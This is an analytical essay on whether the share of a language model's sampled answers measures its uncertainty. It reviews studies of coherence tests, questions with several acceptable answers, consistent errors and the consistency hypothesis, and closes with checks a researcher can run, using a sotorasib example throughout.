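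The share of sampled answers would be a belief about the drug if it also did the other things beliefs do. Kumaran and colleagues' experiments on declining to answer are evidence that a model's confidence does some of these things, though they used an instruction-tuned model and read its confidence from a single token. Calibration also doesn't establish whether a model's shares on related questions are consistent, because a model can be right at the expected rate on each of two questions while its answers to them contradict each other.

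## Checking whether the spread behaves like uncertainty about the world

Someone who is 70 percent sure that sotorasib targets the G12C mutant of KRAS must be at least 70 percent sure that it targets some KRAS mutant, and rewording the questions should not change either figure. If the shares of a model's sampled answers are credences, they should behave the same way. A researcher can check this without knowing any correct answers. Matta and colleagues stated the assumption behind such tests and then devised several of them.

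### Two kinds of randomness

Matta and colleagues represent a model's uncertainty as a probability measure P over possible worlds, each of which settles every question of fact. In some of these worlds sotorasib targets G12C, and in others it targets G12D. For a question x and an answer a, they define two quantities:

c(x, a) = the total probability, under P, of the worlds in which a is the correct answer to x

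g(x, a) = the probability that a sampled response to x gives the answer a

Sampling faithfulness is the assumption that g(x, a) = c(x, a) for every question and answer at the temperature used in the evaluation. The definitions do not guarantee this, because c reflects ignorance of the world and g reflects the sampler's randomness. A model that was certain of G12C but varied its answers could have c = 1 and g = 0.7. A model that was 70 percent sure of G12C and always gave its best guess would have c = 0.7 and g = 1. Matta and colleagues treat c as an ideal that a language model may not have, and test whether the model's measured confidence could come from any c.

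The temperature affects g but not c. For one-token answers, lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the most likely answer, unless that answer already has all the probability or all possible answers are equally likely. Apart from those cases, g can equal c at one temperature at most. So a failure at T = 0.5 does not show that the assumption fails at T = 1.

The assumption is testable because all questions concern the same set of worlds, so credences about related questions must be consistent. This holds even if the questions are asked in separate conversations. A person who thinks "rain and cold" more likely than "rain" is incoherent even if she gives the two estimates on different days.

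### The tests on a reasoning model

Matta and colleagues ran their main experiments on Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a model that reasons before it answers. They drew 16 responses to each question at a temperature of 0.5, had the same model group them by meaning, and used the share of responses that gave the most common answer as the measure of confidence.

One test used two-step questions, such as "Where was the director of Fight Club born?" The easier version, "Where was David Fincher born?", supplies the answer to the first step. Answering the full question takes both steps, so Matta and colleagues argue that a coherent model can't be more confident on the full question than on the easier one. The Qwen model was more confident on the full question in 31.0 percent of cases.

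A related test checked whether confidence followed the product rule. Confidence in the full answer should equal confidence in the first step multiplied by confidence in the second step given the first. The two values differed by 0.257 on average.

For the paraphrase test, Matta and colleagues sampled answers to two wordings of the same factual question and compared the share that went to the most common answer under each wording. The average difference was 0.163. This measure compares only the size of the shares, so a model that answered "Paris" 14 times to one wording and "Lyon" 14 times to the other would show no difference.

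They also ran the tests on other models, using smaller sets of questions. In the five models with reported entailment results, 14 to 40 percent of cases were violations. Judging by the standard errors, each of these rates comes from only about 14 to 40 questions, so the differences between models mean little. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reduced its average error on the product-rule test from 0.244 to 0.144 but hardly changed its sensitivity to wording.

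When the Qwen model instead gave its confidence as a number, only 4.9 percent of the two-step questions produced a violation, and paraphrasing changed the figure by just 0.025. But most of the stated figures were close to 1, and a model that gives a confidence of 1 for everything passes both tests easily. The stated confidence also had a calibration error of 0.778, compared with 0.251 for the sampled shares. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) gives another example, a system that assigns a probability of 1/3 to each of three labels and 2/3 to each "not this label". These probabilities satisfy all the identities the paper tests but give no information about the item in question. Passing such tests is therefore weak evidence of a credence, and interpreting a failure is harder.

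### Belief or measurement

Matta and colleagues say that a violation of the laws of probability could mean either that the model's credences are incoherent or that the sampled shares do not match them. They propose using the paraphrase test to tell which. If a measure gives the same result for every wording but still breaks these laws, the fault probably lies in the credences. The sampled shares change with the wording, so this reasoning doesn't apply to them. Matta and colleagues still describe the violations as failures of the model.

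They point out that the distinction hardly matters to a user who needs coherent probabilities, because the shares are unsuitable either way. It does matter to a researcher who wants to know whether the model has a credence. Incoherent beliefs would still be beliefs, since people's probability judgements also break these rules.

A coherent model can also fail the two-step tests because it is wrong about the first step. Suppose a model wrongly believes that Steven Spielberg directed Fight Club and is 90 percent sure that Spielberg was born in Cincinnati. Asked where the director of Fight Club was born, it answers "Cincinnati" with a confidence of 0.9. Asked where David Fincher was born, it may have little idea. Its beliefs are consistent, even though it is more confident on the supposedly harder question. It would also fail the product-rule test, because it gives Fincher almost no chance of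 being the director. The entailment holds for the correct answers, but not for the ones this model believes. A fairer test would use only questions on which the model reliably gets the first step right.

With that restriction, sampling noise becomes the main concern. If a model is sure Fincher directed the film, the two versions should be equivalent to it, and its true confidence in them should be equal. If each version has the running example's probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and is sampled 16 times, the top share would be higher for the full question about 42 percent of the time by chance alone. The same noise would produce an average difference of about 0.12 between two paraphrases. Both figures would be lower for questions that nearly always get the same answer, so noise could explain much of the reported results but not necessarily all of them. Matta and colleagues attribute the 0.163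 to drawing separate samples for each wording.

The confidence calculation also excludes responses in which the model declines to answer or runs out of space. If the model refuses a hard question in 12 of 16 responses and gives the same answer in the other four, its confidence is 1. If it answers an easier question all 16 times and gives the same answer in 14 of them, its confidence is 0.88. The higher confidence on the hard question counts as a violation, although the model expressed far more doubt about that question.

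Temperature can also create violations, because lowering it can change which of two questions has the higher top share. There is no particular reason to think that T = 0.5 shows the model's own distribution, and even the case for T = 1 is weak for a model trained to reason by reinforcement learning.

Matta and colleagues address the worry about noise by comparing results from 4, 8 and 16 samples per question in six models. Going from 4 to 16 samples reduced the calibration error from 0.436 to 0.339 but increased the average gap between paraphrases from 0.438 to 0.508. They conclude that the violations come from the model's distribution, not from sampling noise. For paraphrases, this is a good argument, because if noise alone caused the gap, more samples should have reduced it, from about 0.18 to 0.12 in the running example. Some of the sensitivity to wording is therefore very likely real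 in those models.

However, the reply covers only paraphrases. Matta and colleagues report no similar comparison for the entailment or product-rule tests, and drawing more samples would not correct for mistaken first steps or excluded refusals. So the evidence that wording affects the shares is fairly strong, but the 31 percent figure is weak evidence of incoherent beliefs. The models are also no longer the strongest available. *Beyond Calibration* notes that in earlier work, GPT-5 gave almost perfectly consistent probabilities for statements and their negations.

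### Several good answers

Sampling faithfulness must fail when a question has more than one good answer. Matta and colleagues assume that exactly one answer is correct, so the credences add up to 1. But when asked to "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War", a model can have a credence near 1 that "Royalists" is a good answer and a credence near 1 that "Parliamentarians" is. These credences add up to about 2, while the shares of sampled answers always add up to 1. If the model's responses are split evenly, each answer has a share of 0.5.

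The question about the Civil War comes from *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), for which Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single answer, one has several acceptable answers, and one is too vague to answer without clarification. They tested 16 measures of uncertainty on five models and scored each measure by how well it identified the answers to discard, with 1 for a perfect measure and 0 for a random one. Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on the single-answer questions and 0.429 on the questions with several good answers, and every other measure also did worse when there were several good answers. This is because several good answers spread out the model's probability even when it knows them all. If the model spreads its probability evenly over N good answers, each has a share of 1/N and the entropy is ln N, which is 2.30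 nats for ten answers.

Ilia and Aziz propose a different measure of confidence, the share of sampled responses that are adequate answers. They draw ten responses at T = 1 and have a second model judge each one. If the responses to "What is a date?" are split between the word's different meanings, semantic entropy is high, but the score is 1 because every response is adequate. The score is close to 0 if nine of the ten responses are the same nonsense, even though semantic entropy is low.

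They tested this on four sizes of OPT, a model that had only been pretrained, using questions about a passage, trivia questions and next-word prediction. Their score predicted errors better than semantic entropy in nearly every comparison. It also did better on 50 ambiguous questions whose responses people had grouped by hand, so poor automatic grouping can't explain why semantic entropy did worse there.

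Ilia and Aziz's score detects errors better partly because it uses outside knowledge. It also did better on questions with only one right answer, which they suggest is because the judge recognises wrong answers even when the model repeats them. The judge's assessment of an answer can't count as the first model's uncertainty. Their experiments do show, however, that varied answers need not mean a model lacks knowledge. They do not consider semantic entropy flawed for questions where only one meaning can be right, such as what sotorasib targets.

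When a question has several correct answers, asking for all of them at once can make the spread a better guide to uncertainty. *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024) contains 2,042 questions that call for a complete list, such as the judges in the first season of a television show. Measures of uncertainty generally did worse on these than on single-answer questions, but agreement among repeated responses still predicted correctness across models and tasks. This is probably because a complete list is itself a single answer, so a model that has learned the list would tend to repeat it.

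Vague questions can cause the opposite error. Goloburda and colleagues removed key details from questions until they couldn't be answered without clarification. The models almost never responded with a clarifying question. Their answers tended to follow one reading consistently, so their uncertainty scores were lower than on questions they got wrong. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that uncertainty measures that work well on unambiguous questions do little better than chance on ambiguous ones.

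### Agreement on a wrong answer

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares semantic entropy with probes trained on labelled right and wrong answers, using the 817 questions about common misconceptions in TruthfulQA. Across four models, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.60, only slightly better than chance, while the probes reached 0.80 to 0.94. For Qwen2-7B, the figures were 0.58 and 0.94.

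Part of that gap may come from the design. The data pair a right and a wrong answer to the same question, and the probes use the network's activity after each answer. Semantic entropy is calculated once for the whole question, so it gives both answers the same score. The probes were also trained on labelled examples, and they were applied to answers the researchers supplied instead of ones the model wrote.

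Cho and colleagues attribute the low scores of output-based measures to TruthfulQA's focus on misconceptions. A model that has learned a misconception gives it confidently, so its outputs reflect its beliefs, whether or not they are true. On three ordinary question sets, they asked Qwen2-7B whether an answer was true and used the probability of "True" as the score. The AUROC was 0.93 to 0.95, about the same as for a simple classifier based on the model's internal activity. On TruthfulQA, the same method's AUROC was 0.48.

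These results show that agreement among samples is a poor guide to error where misconceptions are common, but not that the spread mismeasures the model's uncertainty. A person who firmly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will say so every time, and it would be correct to infer that she is certain, even though her belief is false. If a model has the same false belief, a semantic entropy of zero measures its uncertainty correctly.

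The probes complicate this because they might show that the model "really" knows the right answer. There is some support for that. When Cho and colleagues pushed Qwen2-7B's activity along the direction their probe had found, its error rate varied between 0.61 and 0.52 depending on which way they pushed, so whatever the probe detects does affect the answers a little. But they had used the correct answers to find that direction, and probes trained only on TruthfulQA did little better than chance on other question sets, with an average AUROC between 0.39 and 0.66. A signal that separates right from wrong answers in one dataset need not be the model's belief. The case that the spread misrepresents the model's belief would be stronger if the model also hedged, declined to answer or bet against its own answer on the questions where the probe detects an error.

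Consistent errors also occur outside TruthfulQA. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5. Semantic entropy separated these from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied. The low scores result almost entirely from selecting errors with no spread. The results on model size are more informative. On a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more. As models improve, then, repeated sampling may miss a growing proportion of their remaining mistakes.

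The low temperature makes such errors look more common. If a wrong answer has a probability of 0.9 at T = 1 and the only other answer has 0.1, all 15 draws give the wrong answer 21 percent of the time at T = 1 but 83 percent of the time at T = 0.5. In those cases, the low temperature hides some doubt that is present in the model's distribution. Other models can reveal some of these errors too. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. A second model's disagreement is useful evidence that the first is wrong, but it is not the first model's uncertainty.

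### Testing the consistency hypothesis

Methods based on repeated sampling rely on right answers resembling each other more than wrong ones do. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, turned this idea into three statements that they could test:

- Sim-Correct: a correct response is more similar to the other correct responses than an incorrect response is.
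- Sim-Separate: correct responses are more similar to each other than incorrect responses are to each other.
- Sim-Any: a correct response is more similar to all the other responses than an incorrect response is.

Only Sim-Any directly helps someone who doesn't know which responses are correct. To test the statements, Xiao and colleagues drew 30 responses per question, five at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. They measured the similarity of two responses mainly as the number of distinct words they share divided by the number that appear in either. They compared the average similarity for correct and incorrect responses on eight datasets covering question answering, summarising and writing database queries.

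All three statements held on average in all eight datasets, and Sim-Correct had the largest differences. On Natural Questions, the average similarity in the Sim-Any comparison was 0.22 higher for correct responses. The differences were smaller for summaries, probably because good summaries of the same article can vary a lot. They were also smaller for two of the three sets of database queries when the model was fine-tuned for the task, perhaps because its wrong answers had become less varied. Scores based on Sim-Any had an AUROC of about 0.80 to 0.85 on two question sets and about 0.75 on database queries.

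A pattern that holds on average may not hold for a particular question, so Xiao and colleagues also divided each dataset into random groups and ran a t-test on each group. Smaller groups passed less often, though they also gave the test less data. On Natural Questions, groups had to contain about five questions for 60 percent of them to pass. A researcher with one question about sotorasib therefore can't count on the pattern holding for it.

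The tests also favour the hypothesis in two ways. First, they pool the responses to several questions. If easy questions get consistent, correct answers and hard ones get varied, incorrect answers, a group can pass even if correct and incorrect responses to the same question are equally similar to the rest. Second, for question answering, Xiao and colleagues counted a response as correct if its wording was close enough to a reference answer, and responses that resemble the same text tend to resemble each other. Database queries, however, counted as correct if they returned the right data, regardless of how they were written. The hypothesis held for them too, so the wording rule can't be the whole explanation.

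The results are a good reason to use agreement to detect errors. But they don't test sampling faithfulness, because the hypothesis relates agreement to correctness, not to what the model believes. The responses also come from a mix of six temperatures, so they don't follow the answer distribution at any one setting.

### Checks a researcher can run

The researcher can check her 70 percent figure with four kinds of prompt. She should first ask her original question twice, with a separate set of draws each time, to see how much the shares differ by chance. With 100 draws in each set, the difference has a standard error of about 0.065 when the true share is 0.7. With 16 draws in each set, the standard error is about 0.16, which is too large for her to detect most of the differences she might care about. She should also count refusals separately instead of dropping them.

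1. Paraphrase the question. The share of G12C itself should stay the same, and not merely the share of whichever answer is most common. She can also put an irrelevant sentence before the question, as Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) did in *Is This Your Final Answer?* They compared the answers with and without such a sentence. Across 16 models, the stability of the answers predicted correctness better than agreement under a single prompt on all six of their benchmarks. On arithmetic word problems, for example, the AUROC was 0.917 against 0.861. Agreement across paraphrases did slightly worse than agreement under a single prompt. So paraphrasing is not necessarily a better error detector, but it does show whether the share depends on the wording.

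2. Ask questions whose answers follow from the first. In the name G12C, the 12 is a position in the KRAS protein and the C is the amino acid found there in the mutant. If the model gives G12C a share of 0.7 and G12D a share of 0.3, it should always say yes when asked whether the drug targets a mutation at position 12. When asked whether the drug targets G12C, it should say yes about 70 percent of the time if the shares are credences at that temperature. If it says yes every time, sampling faithfulness has failed for at least one of the two prompts. Unlike the questions about film directors, these don't depend on an earlier step that the model might have got wrong.

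3. Repeat the tests at T = 1 without cut-offs. If a violation appears at 0.5 but not at 1, the setting is the likely cause. If it appears at both, it is harder to blame on the temperature. When the provider does not let users change the temperature, the other checks still work, but they test the whole deployed system.

4. Include questions with several good answers. Sotorasib and adagrasib both target G12C, so "Name a drug that targets KRAS G12C" has at least two. A model that knows both and names each half the time has an entropy of 0.69 nats, higher than the 0.61 for a 70–30 split between G12C and G12D. If her measure ranks the drug-naming question as the more uncertain of the two, she can't read a high score as ignorance without first checking how many answers are acceptable. She can then ask for every drug of this kind and see whether the model gives the same list each time.
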